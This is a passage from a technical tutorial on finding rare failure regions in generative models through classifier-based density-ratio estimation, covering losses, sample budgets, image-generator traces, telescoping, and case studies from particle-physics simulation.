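The architecture should suit the type of data. Xu and colleagues used convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, for images and fully connected networks for gut bacteria data. Das and colleagues used fully connected networks for showers and collisions, and a specialized network for jets. They reduced the size of the jet network to save computing time and report that this had minimal effect on the results. A small network may not be enough for a rarer failure, however.

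### How little a rare region changes the loss

Most classifiers train on the log loss (or logistic loss), the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, a classifier that always outputs ½ has an average loss of log 2, or 0.6931 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Suppose the model completely misses a region with share ε and is otherwise perfect. The ideal classifier outputs 1 inside the region and (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) outside. Its average loss is

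½[(2 − ε) log(2 − ε) − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)] ≈ log 2 − 0.35ε.

The approximation holds because each real sample in the region adds log 2 to the loss when the classifier outputs ½ and nothing when it outputs 1. These samples make up a fraction ε/2 of the pool, so learning the region lowers the average loss by ½ · 0.693 · ε. If the missing region holds 1% of the real data, the loss falls from 0.6931 to 0.6897. If it holds 0.1%, the loss falls only to 0.6928.

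*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) gives the general rule that the lowest possible log loss equals a constant minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ by comparing each with their equal mixture. A rare failure barely changes this divergence, so it barely changes the loss.

Small errors on ordinary samples can cancel such a gain. A network may learn the missing region perfectly but make small random errors in the weights it assigns to ordinary samples. If log w varies among these samples with standard deviation s around zero, the loss rises by about s²/8. When s is about 1.7√ε, this increase cancels the gain, and the validation loss is no better than that of a constant ½, even though the network has located the failure. For a region of 0.1%, this value of s is about 0.05, so random errors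 of about 5% in the ordinary weights are enough.

Early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss no longer falls, may therefore stop before the network learns the region, or discard the version that has learned it. Regularization can also keep the network from learning the region. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large parameters, so training will leave the region unlearned if representing it adds more to the penalty than the 0.35ε it removes from the loss. The region also provides few training examples. In a batch of 500 real and 500 generated samples, a region with 0.1% of the generated samples contributes half a sample on average, and about 60% of batches contain none.

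One alternative is to lower the learning rate when progress stalls and keep training. Das and colleagues cut the rate by a factor of ten whenever progress stalled for five passes through the data, and scheduled 150 passes for showers and 50 for collisions. Another option is to save several versions of the network and compare their most extreme weights as well as their average loss. But longer training with less regularization makes it easier for the network to memorize individual samples.

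### Losses that fit the ratio directly

KLIEP and uLSIF are two of the best-known methods for estimating w without first training a classifier. Both usually represent w as a weighted sum of kernels, which here are bump-shaped functions centred on chosen samples. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the user typically fixes these functions in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own.

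The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), as given in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026), maximizes the average of log w over the real samples while requiring w to average 1 over the generated ones. The true weight satisfies this requirement because p_gen · w = p_data, which integrates to 1.

Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimizes the squared error of the estimated weight, averaged over the model's samples. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square gives an objective that requires only an average over real samples and one over generated samples. The minimum has an explicit formula, which makes the method fast. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) uses uLSIF partly for this reason.

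Both methods have trouble with missing regions. Suppose one of the functions is zero at every generated sample but positive at some real ones. Increasing its coefficient raises the average over the real samples and leaves the average over the generated ones unchanged, so KLIEP's objective can grow without limit. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) shows that a version of KLIEP that models log w can also have no best solution. uLSIF avoids this by penalizing large coefficients, but then the penalty largely determines the weight in the missing region. The region may also not get a kernel. A common default places 100 kernels on randomly chosen real samples, so a region with 0.1% of the real data has only about a one in ten chance of getting one.

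Awaya and colleagues propose the balancing loss, which fits a function v by minimizing

(average of 1/v over real samples) + (average of v over generated samples).

At a point with real density a and generated density b, the sum a/v + b·v is smallest at v = √(a/b), so the best v is the square root of w. The loss gets its name because, with this v, the weighted densities a/v and b·v are equal everywhere. Awaya and colleagues build v from many small decision trees, and Xu and colleagues have used the same loss with neural networks. For a missing region with share ε, the minimum falls from 2 to about 2 − ε. This drop is again proportional to the region's share, so the loss doesn't solve the problem of rare regions either.

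In one test, Awaya and colleagues simulated two sets of two-dimensional data, each with five clusters of equal size, and moved one cluster in one of the sets. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated log w.

| Method | 5,000 samples of each kind | 9,000 and 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, balancing loss | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| Boosted trees as a classifier (AdaBoost) | 0.047 | 0.118 |
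| KLIEP | 0.307 | 0.312 |
| uLSIF | 0.388 | 0.389 |

KLIEP did not capture the moved cluster. uLSIF captured it but also estimated sizable differences where there were none. The results support using flexible tree models over kernel methods, though Awaya and colleagues ran KLIEP and uLSIF with a software package's default settings. The results are also weak evidence about rare failures, because the moved cluster made up a fifth of each set.

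The classifier's larger error with unequal samples is part of an argument that ratios derived from classifiers are biased when the sample sizes differ. AdaBoost starts with an output of ½ for every sample and improves it in small steps, so stopping early leaves the outputs too close to ½. With 100 real and 900 generated samples, the correction for unequal sizes turns an output of ½ into a weight of 9, where 1 would mean no difference. Awaya and colleagues demonstrate this upward bias with a deliberately small set of trees and note that it is weaker when cross-validation chooses the number of trees.

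The bias comes from the starting point and the early stop, not from classification as such. Gutmann and colleagues build the sample sizes into the log loss, and with large samples exactly log w minimizes it, even when the sizes differ. For boosted trees, Awaya and colleagues show that giving both sets equal total weight turns AdaBoost's loss into the balancing loss. Drawing equal numbers from both sets at each training step applies the same remedy to a neural network. AdaBoost was somewhat less accurate even with equal samples, which Awaya and colleagues attribute to components designed for classification. They did not test a neural network with the log loss, so their comparison is not a reason to abandon that approach.

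### Averaging several classifiers

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will assign different weights to ordinary samples, because many of the small differences in weight among those samples are random. If both networks have learned a missing region, they assign similar weights there. Averaging their values of log w therefore reduces the random variation and preserves the signal from the region.

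Averaging M networks with independent errors reduces s² by a factor of M. The errors cancel the gain when s² is about 2.8ε, so if each of ten networks has errors just large enough to hide a region of 1%, their average could reveal one of 0.1%. The real benefit is smaller because networks trained on the same samples share some of their errors, and versions saved from a single training run share even more. The 25 outputs that Das and colleagues combined for jets came from only five runs, so combining them helped less than combining 25 independent networks would have.

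Averaging also reduces the weight of a region that only some networks have learned. If three out of ten networks give the region a weight of 99 and the other seven give it a weight of 1, averaging log w produces a combined weight of about 4, and averaging the outputs C produces about 1.8. It therefore helps to look at each network's extreme weights before combining them.

### A budget for a region of 0.1%

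Suppose we want to find a missing region that makes up 0.1% of the reference distribution, and we have 200,000 reference samples, about 200 of them from that region. We could reasonably divide the samples as follows.

| Purpose | Reference samples | Expected in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100,000 | 100 |
| Validation | 20,000 | 20 |
| Searching for regions | 40,000 | 40 |
| Confirming a region | 40,000 | 40 |

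Each part needs at least as many generated samples. The figure of a hundred training examples is our judgement, because Das and colleagues did not test how few examples of a region are enough. The region lowers the validation loss by only 0.00035, so we would train several networks and inspect their weights instead of choosing the one with the lowest loss.

The strength of the confirmation test depends on how precisely the search locates the region. If the search finds it exactly, we expect 40 real samples and no generated ones. If real and generated samples were equally common there, the chance of this result would be about one in a trillion. But a search will rarely be so precise. Suppose the candidate region contains half of the missing samples and an equal number of ordinary ones. We would then expect 40 real and 20 generated samples, and the chance of a result at least this lopsided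 toward real samples would be about 1 in 150. Drawing 400,000 generated samples for this step instead of 40,000 measures more precisely how often the model generates samples in the region, and lowers the chance to about 1 in 7,000 with no additional real data.

Cross-validation makes better use of the real samples. We could combine the first three parts, divide the 160,000 samples into five groups, and train five classifiers, each leaving out a different group. Each classifier would train on about 128 examples from the region, and we would score each sample with the classifier that had not trained on it. The confirmation set must remain separate.

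If an overproduced region makes up 0.1% of the model's output, a million generated training samples would include about 1,000 examples of it. Each training step should still draw equal numbers of real and generated samples. If none of the 40,000 real confirmation samples falls in the region, its real share is below about 0.0075% with 95% confidence, so its weight is below about 0.075.

With only 10,000 reference samples, the same split would leave five real examples for training and two for confirmation if the missing region held 0.1% of the real data. The region would need to hold 2% of the real data to provide 100 training examples.

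## When the two sets are too easy to tell apart

So far we have assumed that the classifier cannot tell ordinary generated samples from real ones, so that only a failure region separates the two sets. This assumption is often false for image generators. A classifier can identify nearly all of their images as generated, whatever the images show, so its AUC is close to 1. Its weights then mostly reflect the difference from real images that all the generated images share, which makes local failures hard to find.

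### Real photographs and diffusion models

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes standard image classifiers trained to separate photographs from the output of diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step from a random start. The photographs came from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Each ImageNet source supplied 100,000 training and 50,000 validation images, and each CIFAR-10 source supplied 50,000 and 10,000. The generators had very good FIDs, between about 1.8 and 3.7. The table gives the accuracy of three classifier architectures in percent.

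| Photographs | Generator | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | U-ViT | 99.92 | 99.96 | 98.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 96.25 | 98.43 | 89.38 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | U-ViT-H/2 | 99.95 | 99.89 | 98.06 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | EDM2-XXL | 99.73 | 86.44 | 95.15 |

Eight of the twelve accuracies exceeded 98%. With the full ImageNet training set and 1.28 million generated images, ResNet-50 reached 100% accuracy. A GAN and a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models, were about as easy to recognize.

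As a control, You and colleagues gave the classifiers two sets from the same generator, and the accuracy fell to between 50.1% and 50.8%. The classifiers therefore don't find differences where none exist. But this control can't reveal differences in file processing between photographs and generated images. The description of the data preparation covers resizing and cropping but not compression. Compression is unlikely to explain all of the classifiers' accuracy on photographs and generated images, because the same classifiers also separated the images of two generators, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, with accuracies of 86% to 99.7%. Nineteen graduate students with machine learning experience did little better than chance at that task.

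In a further test, a ResNet-50 trained on only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each 256-pixel image still reached 99.78%. A patch that small covers 1/256 of the picture and seldom shows its subject, so the classifier must have relied on texture. Tests on images filtered by spatial frequency were consistent with this. The classifier did well when given only the finest detail and struggled only when given just the very coarsest.

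Pre-training the classifier made a large difference on the small CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies in the table come from networks pre-trained to recognize ImageNet photographs. The same architectures trained from scratch scored only 53% to 57%. A team that switches from a classifier trained from scratch to a pre-trained one may see accuracy rise from near chance to near perfect, even if the generator hasn't changed.

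The generators date from 2022 to 2024, and You and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other models and data sets.

### How a shared trace hides a local failure

Suppose a generator leaves a faint trace in all but one in 22,000 of its portraits, and one in 22,000 real portraits happens to show the same pattern. Suppose the generator also still draws hats a hundred times too rarely, and the trace is equally common with and without hats. The weight is then the product of two factors, one for the content and one for the trace. An ordinary real portrait without the trace has a weight of about 22,000, and one with a hat has a weight of about 2.2 million. Selecting samples with weights above 50 therefore returns practically the whole reference set.

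The generated portraits are even more misleading. Those with hats still have an average weight of 100, but almost all of it comes from the one in 22,000 that lacks the trace. The rest each have a weight of 1/220. A sample of a thousand generated portraits with hats would probably contain only portraits with the trace, so the model would appear to overproduce hats.

In principle, real portraits with hats still have weights a hundred times those of other real portraits. But a trained classifier is unlikely to learn this. Without the trace, learning about hats would lower the log loss on each real portrait with a hat from 0.69 to 0.01. Once the classifier has learned the trace, that loss is already 0.000045, and learning about hats can only reduce it to about 0.0000005, a gain some 15,000 times smaller. In practice, the strength of the trace also varies from image to image. If this variation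 changes log w by more than about 5, it exceeds the effect of hats, which is log 100, or 4.6.

If a network separates the training sets perfectly, the log loss has no minimum, because scaling up the last layer's outputs always lowers it further. How extreme the weights become then depends on regularization and on when training stops. Other training choices limit the weights artificially. For example, You et al. used label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. This is harmless for measuring accuracy, but even an ideal classifier trained this way never outputs more than 0.95, which the usual formula converts to a weight of 19.

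Processing both sets identically removes the traces of file formats, but some of the traces that the generator itself leaves will remain.

### When the ratio does not exist

The separation is more fundamental if the two distributions have different supports. The weight is then infinite where real samples occur but the model has zero probability, and zero where only the model produces samples. Where neither distribution has any probability, the weight is undefined (0/0) and the classifier's output is meaningless.

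A small restriction on sampling can cause such a mismatch in text. A language model normally gives every token some probability, but the software that samples from it often discards the least likely tokens at each step. Suppose the discarded tokens have a combined probability of 5% at every step, and the model is otherwise perfect. The chance that a real 200-token text contains none of them is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. Nearly every real text then has an infinite weight, and the few that the software could produce have a weight of about 0.000035.

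Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of density ratios for sequences such as texts and molecular simulations, distinguish three problems:

- missing coverage, where one source produces samples that the other never does
- thin overlap, where the ratio exists but has no upper limit
- singular distributions, which concentrate on separate sets, so that no ratio exists at all

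Two sets of images could be singular if each lay on its own thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating missing coverage as thin overlap. Capping large weights stabilizes the calculations, but it can't recover a value the data don't determine. A fitted ratio is an extrapolation outside the region the samples cover. They recommend reporting bounds in such cases. If no generated samples were found in a region, the number examined can be used to set a lower limit on the region's average weight.

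The survey overstates the problem when it claims that the two distributions of whole sequences are singular if there is a single step at which one source can do something the other cannot. In the example above, one real text in 29,000 still has an ordinary, finite weight. The distributions approach singularity only as the texts grow longer.

Adding the same random noise to both sets of images makes a ratio exist everywhere, but it is the ratio of the two blurred distributions, which may not show a narrow failure region. Chen and colleagues list the choice of noise level as an open problem. They also point out that researchers have no common standard for reporting how much two distributions overlap, and almost never know the true ratio in realistic cases.

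### The density chasm

Even when the ratio exists everywhere, a classifier may be unable to estimate it. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio, so the training loss hardly penalizes the error. In their experiments, estimates from a single classifier usually worked when the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence was below about 20 nats and became severely inaccurate above that.

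Since this divergence is the average of log w over the real samples, a value of 20 nats means that a typical real sample lies where the model's density is about e²⁰, or 485 million, times lower than the real density. A generated set of any practical size will contain no samples like it, so the classifier can learn that the weight is large but not how large.

The divergence between two sets of complex data easily reaches 20 nats, because small differences add up. In a 200-token text, 0.1 nats per token is enough. A 256 × 256 pixel colour image consists of almost 200,000 numbers, so an average of about 0.0001 nats per number is enough.

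Rhodes and colleagues isolated the cause with a one-dimensional example that used two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.000001. Their classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly. They found the best value of the parameter by trying a grid of values. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the truth, and neither the model nor the optimization could explain the error. Over the range they tested, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

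The limit of 20 nats is a rule of thumb from experiments. The standard formula for two normal distributions gives a divergence of only about 13 nats in this example, so staying below 20 does not guarantee a good estimate.

### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

The remedy proposed by Rhodes and colleagues divides one easy classification problem into several harder ones. Let p₀ be the distribution of the reference data and p_m that of the model, and place distributions p₁ to p_{m−1} between them. Then

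w(x) = p₀(x)/p_m(x) = [p₀(x)/p₁(x)] · [p₁(x)/p₂(x)] · … · [p_{m−1}(x)/p_m(x)],

because every intermediate density appears once above and once below a fraction line. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each real sample x₀ at random with a generated sample x_m.
2. Mix each pair in gradually changing proportions. For continuous data, the k-th mixture is √(1 − α_k²)·x₀ + α_k·x_m, where α_k rises from 0 to 1. For discrete data, the first k blocks come from the generated sample and the rest from the real one.
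3. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring sets. The classifiers can share most of their layers.
4. Evaluate all the classifiers at the same point x and multiply their ratios.

In the one-dimensional example, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000.

In another experiment, closer to the evaluation of a generative model, Rhodes and colleagues fitted three models to images of handwritten digits and estimated the ratio between the digits and each model. Multiplying a model's density by the estimated ratio gives a corrected model, which should fit the digits better if the ratio is accurate. They measured the fit in bits per pixel, where lower is better. For the crudest model, a Gaussian, a single classifier improved the fit from 2.01 to 1.96 at best, while telescoping improved it to about 1.35. Telescoping added very little for the strongest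 model, a neural network already close to the data, which started at 1.12 and reached about 1.10 with the single classifier and 1.09 with telescoping.

The drawback is that the errors in the m ratios accumulate. Suppose each of ten ratios has an error of 0.1 in its logarithm. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the product is off by about 0.3. If they all have the same sign, it is off by 1, which makes the weight wrong by a factor of 2.7.

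Each classifier trains on two neighbouring sets of mixtures, but computing w for a real portrait requires evaluating all of them on that portrait, which may look nothing like the mixtures near the model's end of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but found that it did no harm in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023), by Srivastava, Han and colleagues, including Rhodes and Gutmann, showed that it can do harm. In a test with two well-separated normal distributions and three intermediate ones, all four classifiers were accurate on their training data but not on samples from the two original distributions, and the product of their estimated ratios was also wrong.

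### One classifier with several classes

Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a single classifier on all the sets at once. It sorts samples into real, generated and one or more auxiliary classes, and computes a score h for each class. The class probabilities are proportional to exp(h), multiplied by the share of each class in the training data. The log weight is the difference between two scores:

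log w(x) = h_real(x) − h_gen(x).

The auxiliary samples must overlap with both the real and the generated ones. They supply training data in the gap between the two sets, where a two-class classifier can assign almost any value without penalty. Each score is trained on samples from all the classes, so none has to be evaluated on unfamiliar data. In one dimension, a single very broad auxiliary distribution is enough. For images, Srivastava and colleagues make auxiliary samples by combining parts of real and generated ones.

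The table compares the methods on Gaussian distributions. It shows the KL divergence in nats, calculated by averaging the estimated log ratios.

| Test | True value | Two-class classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, means 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, means 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
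| 320 dimensions, same means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The two-class classifier gave estimates between 20 and 29 nats whatever the true value was. The multinomial method was the most accurate overall, although it overestimated one divergence by 20%. These tests somewhat favoured all the methods, because the classifiers used quadratic functions and the log ratio of two Gaussians is exactly quadratic. In further tests on heavier-tailed distributions, where the quadratic form was wrong, the multinomial estimates stayed within about 10% of the truth. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bounds on the error and that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the results.

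None of this shows that either remedy finds rare failures, because errors in rare regions barely affect an average log ratio. If a method underestimated the weight by a factor of 100 in a region with 1% of the real data, the average would change by only 0.046 nats. In the first row of the table, the multinomial estimate varied by about 2 nats between runs.

### Comparing the sets in a feature space

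Telescoping and multinomial classification are meant to estimate w accurately, but even an accurate estimate includes the generator's trace. Someone checking whether the model draws enough hats has to remove that trace before comparing the sets.

Making the two sets harder to tell apart requires features that discard information. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a reversible transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged, so it can't bring the sets closer together. Features that discard the trace distinguishing the sets do bring them closer, but they may also discard the information needed to find the failure.

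You et al. tested the features of two pre-trained networks. MAE had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and MoCo v3 to recognize altered versions of the same image. A linear classifier on these features separated real from generated images with 65% to 92% accuracy. For U-ViT-H/2, the classifier reached 92% with MAE and 77% with MoCo v3, while the full networks had recognized that model's images at least 98% of the time. The features weakened the trace but did not remove it, and a more flexible classifier might recover more of it from the same features.

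Blurring is simpler, but it has a clearer drawback: it removes fine detail. The coarsest filter used by You and colleagues, the only one that made classification difficult, kept less than 1% of the frequencies in a 256-pixel image. That leaves about as much detail as a picture 21 pixels wide. A classifier might still detect a missing category of large, colourful hats in such pictures, but it would not detect a failure to draw earrings or legible lettering.

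One can also compare two versions of the same generator with each other rather than with real data. You et al. found that the smallest and largest EDM2 models were hard to tell apart, with three classifiers reaching accuracies of 57%, 60% and 75%. If both versions leave the same trace, it cancels in the ratio of their densities. The remaining weights show what one version produces more often than the other, which would help find failures introduced by an update. But this comparison can't reveal a region that both versions miss.

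### The relative density ratio

A different response is to replace w by a quantity that always has a finite value. Xu and colleagues use the relative density ratio, which divides the real density by an equal mixture of the two:

r(x) = p_data(x) / [½·p_data(x) + ½·p_gen(x)] = 2w(x) / (1 + w(x)).

The ratio r is 0 where only the model produces samples, 1 where the two densities are equal, and 2 where only real samples occur. Its denominator is positive wherever either source has samples, so r is defined there even if the two supports differ. A classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples outputs C = w/(1 + w), so r = 2C.

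This bounded scale has a drawback, which Chen and colleagues describe as a change in the quantity being estimated. A weight of 100, meaning that the model produces a kind of sample a hundred times too rarely, becomes r = 1.980. A weight of 10,000 becomes r = 1.9998, which is only about 0.02 higher. An exact r could be converted back to w, but an estimate with an error of 0.02 can't distinguish the two cases. The benefit of the bounded scale is that one badly overestimated weight can no longer dominate a plot or an average.

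Xu and colleagues compared the two ratios on pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions. They trained the same small neural network to estimate either w or r from 1,000 samples of each distribution, then moved the means further apart. As the distance grew, the true w rose towards infinity and its estimates fell far short. The estimates of r were more robust, but in one case they were badly wrong in a region with few samples. They also depended on the function that keeps the network's output between 0 and 2.

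Xu and colleagues summarize the overall difference with the squared Hellinger distance between the real density and the mixture, which is 1 minus the integral of the square root of their product. If the two sources do not overlap, the mixture density is half the real density wherever real samples occur. The integral is then 1/√2, and the score reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. With the means 8 apart, the score estimated from r was almost exactly this maximum. The Hellinger distance between the two original distributions should have been close to 1, but the estimate based on w was far lower.

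This score is no better than the AUC at revealing a rare failure. If a model misses 1% of the real data and is otherwise perfect, the score is only about 0.0004. A detectable trace in every generated sample raises the score to its maximum, where it can no longer rank generators.

The individual values of r are more informative. In a simulated example with partly overlapping supports, Xu and colleagues found a cluster of real samples near 2, a cluster of generated samples near 0, and a mixed group between them. If a shared trace separates the sets, the middle group disappears. In the portrait example, an ordinary real portrait has r = 1.99991 and a real portrait with a hat has r = 1.999999. A histogram of r with nearly all real samples at one end and nearly all generated samples at the other is therefore a reason to look for a shared trace before interpreting any single value.

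## From extreme weights to a described region

Each weight applies to a single sample. If 80 of 10,000 real portraits have weights above 10, someone who wants to repair the model or decide whether the failure matters needs to know what those 80 have in common, for example that most of the people wear hats. They also need to know how often real and generated portraits fit that description.

### The procedure

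The following steps extend the procedure that Das and colleagues used on physics data.

1. Compute the weights of real and generated samples that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Plot the distribution of the weights for each set, with logarithmic axes.
3. Select the real samples with weights above an upper threshold and the generated samples with weights below a lower one.
4. Compare each selection with the whole set it came from, one interpretable feature at a time, and look for values that are much more common in the selection.
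5. If a selection contains several distinct groups, separate them. Write a rule for each group that a person can read and a program can apply.
6. Apply each rule to all the samples in both sets, whatever their weights, and compare the shares.

On a linear axis, weights of 0.1 and 0.01 nearly overlap, although they represent a tenfold and a hundredfold excess. A logarithmic axis gives equal factors equal space. The count axis should also be logarithmic, because on a linear one a tail of 100 samples is barely visible next to a peak of 9,900.

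The two selections come from different sets because most samples with large weights are real and most with small weights are generated. A generated portrait with a weight of 100 is one of the few the model drew with a hat. If the model draws no hats, the generated set contains no example of the failure.

A strict threshold selects few samples, while a loose one adds many ordinary samples that make it harder to see what the others have in common. No threshold suits every problem, so it helps to try several. A real group should usually make up more of the selection as the threshold becomes stricter. The weights need not be accurate for this step, as long as they put the right samples in the tails. In one test, Das and colleagues found that the smallest weights were probably too extreme, but the selected samples still revealed the poorly modelled regions.

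Suppose that 60 of the 80 selected portraits show hats. Hats appear in 1% of all real portraits and in 75% of the selection, which suggests the rule "the person wears a hat". Applied to all 10,000 real and 10,000 generated portraits, the rule finds 100 real ones and one generated. It drops the 20 false alarms and picks up 40 hats that the classifier had underrated. It also gives a weight of 100 by counting, without relying on the classifier's output, which can understate a failure badly. A rule that is too broad loses the effect. If "something covers the hair" also fits another 5% of both sets, the counts become 600 and 501, and the weight is only 1.2. (The final count should use fresh samples.)

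### Three shapes of the weight distribution

The plot from the second step often gives a first idea of what is wrong. Das and colleagues describe three typical shapes.

When the generated data lacks a feature of the real data, the weights on the real set have a tail of large values, while their main peak stays close to 1, as in the jet-mass tail cut.

A tail of small weights in the generated set is often a sign of a wrong boundary. Many quantities have hard limits that a smooth model oversteps. For example, a model of exam results might give some students 103 points out of 100. The reference density is zero beyond the limit, so the ideal weight there is also zero. This can be easy to fix by enforcing the known limit when generating samples.

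The remaining shape comes from a sharp feature that the model blurs. If the model makes a narrow peak too wide, the weights are above 1 at the centre and below 1 on both sides. None of them need be extreme, but the main peak of the weight distribution moves away from 1. Suppose 30% of the generated samples lie at the centre and have a weight of 1.5. Since weights average 1 over the generated set, the other 70% must average 0.79. The plot then has a main peak below 1 and a smaller bump near 1.5.

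The shift can also go the other way. If 90% of the generated samples lie at the centre with a weight of 1.08, the remaining 10% average 0.28, and the plot shows a main peak just above 1 with a tail of small weights. Das and colleagues saw shifts in both directions, one in the Z boson mass and the other in their smeared jet masses. A tail of small weights can therefore result from a wrong boundary or a blurred peak, and the only way to tell which is to check the features of the selected samples.

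### Photon showers

A calorimeter is a detector that stops particles and measures the energy they deposit. A photon entering it sets off a cascade of further particles, called a shower. Das and colleagues studied a simplified calorimeter with three layers, each divided into small cells called voxels. Their reference data came from Geant4, a detailed simulator. Their generative model was a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into samples.

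They selected showers with weights above 1.6 or below 0.6. For each layer they then looked at the total energy, the number of voxels with any energy, and the fraction of the energy in the brightest voxel. The selected showers fell into three groups.

| Weight | Energy in the last layer | Other properties | Model produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 | none (below 0.1 MeV) | a few faint voxels in the first two layers | too few |
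| below 0.6 | a small amount, all in one voxel | a few faint voxels in the first two layers | too many |
| above 1.6 | more than usual | almost no energy in the first layer | too few |

The two kinds of faint shower matched in every feature of the first two layers that Das and colleagues examined. They differed only in whether the last layer was empty or had a single active voxel, so the researchers treat them as one error. A plausible conjecture is that the error comes from the noise added to voxels during training. A voxel counts as empty if its energy is below a fixed minimum, and the noise can put a very faint voxel on either side of that minimum. The model may therefore turn some showers with an empty last layer into showers with one active voxel there. The researchers suggest using different noise, or none, to improve the generator.

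The showers with little energy in the first layer start late. A photon must convert into an electron and a positron to start a shower, and it sometimes travels a long way before converting. A positron loses energy to the material continuously, so its showers rarely start late. When Das and colleagues made the same selection for positrons, the showers did have energy in the first layer. This agreement with known physics makes it less likely that the group of late photon showers is an artifact of the classifier.

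If the weights are accurate, a threshold of 1.6 means the model produces each selected kind of shower at most 63% as often as it should. Producing too few of these showers could be a much milder failure than missing a category entirely. Das and colleagues describe the selected groups with histograms but do not report what share of all showers each group makes up, so the size of the problem is unknown.

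### Collisions with a Z boson and jets

Das and colleagues tested two versions of their Z-boson generator. The older one blurred the boson's mass peak when there were two or three jets. The classifier gave weights of about 1.5 at the centre of the peak and 0.6 to 0.8 on its sides, which produced the shifted main peak described above.

The newer version fixed most of this, and the main peak of the weights returned to 1. The tails remained, and the tail of large weights was sizeable for three-jet events. The selected events differed most clearly in the angular distance between jets. The generator missed an excess of jets between 0.4 and 1.5 apart in real collisions, so events with this separation had large weights. It also produced jets closer together than the 0.4 boundary, and at least 95% of the two- and three-jet events with weights below 0.06 contained such a pair.

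The rule "two jets closer than 0.4" is very easy to understand, and it covers 95% of the selected events. A full assessment also needs the fraction of small-weight events among all generated events that fit the rule. If that fraction were low, the rule would be too broad.

Das and colleagues then plotted many other quantities for events in the tails. Two stood out, the mass and the rapidity of the jet with the least momentum. Rapidity describes the jet's direction relative to the beam. Physicists routinely check the rapidity but not usually the mass. Both discrepancies fell within the generator's own error bars, so an ordinary comparison of histograms would not have revealed them. Applying the weights to the generated events brought both distributions into agreement with the reference.

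The error bars came from a Bayesian version of the generator, which estimates the uncertainty of its learned density. They also helped to identify the causes of the failures. For the mass and rapidity of the weakest jet, the error bars were wide enough to cover the discrepancy, and Das and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of three-jet events in the training data. For jets that lie close together, the error bars did not cover the discrepancy. The network had failed to learn the feature in either its density or its uncertainty. They conclude that this failure comes from the network's design, so more data of the same kind might not fix it.

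### Tails with no common feature

The fourth step can also fail to find a compact group. Showers from pions are more complicated than those from photons because pions interact with atomic nuclei, and the generator modelled them less well. Das and colleagues found that the generator needed corrections almost everywhere. They could still list some general faults, though none was confined to a small region. The generator blurred the sharp lower edge of the energy distribution and produced too many showers that had few active voxels or no energy in the second or third layer.

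In *Kicking it Off(-shell) with Direct Diffusion*, Butter, Ježo and colleagues (2023) tested a model that turns approximate simulations of top-quark pairs into more exact ones. They used the same thresholds of 0.6 and 1.6, which selected 12.3% and 6.2% of the samples. The events in both tails looked much alike in the quantities they examined. The one clear difference was that events with small weights were more common on both sides of the top-quark mass peak, where the model produced slightly too many events. They concluded that the tails came from noise due to limited training data and that the model missed no local features.

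Comparing the two tails is a useful test, because a missing region should appear only among the large weights, but similar tails do not rule out every local failure. Suppose people in real portraits always wear a hat and coat of the same colour, black or white, while the model generates the two colours independently. The real portraits with large weights would contain black and white hats in the usual proportions, and likewise for coats, so the failure would show up only if both colours were compared together.

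The classifier can also miss a fault that is plain in an ordinary histogram. In *CaloDREAM*, Favaro, Ore and colleagues (2024) generated electron showers in calorimeters with 6,480 and 40,500 voxels. The weights correlated with a measure of how deep the showers reached, so they suspected errors in how the layers fit together. One variant of their model, which works in a compressed representation of the shower, also spread small amounts of energy over too many voxels. Histograms of the voxel energies showed this clearly, but the classifier, a simple fully connected network, did not detect it. A search by weights should therefore supplement the usual plots.

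### Digits, faces and gut bacteria

Physicists can describe a selection in terms of energies and angles, but for other data someone has to supply the descriptive features. For these features, Xu and colleagues used labels that came with their data. They worked with the relative density ratio r, which ranges from 0 for overproduced samples to 2 for missing ones.

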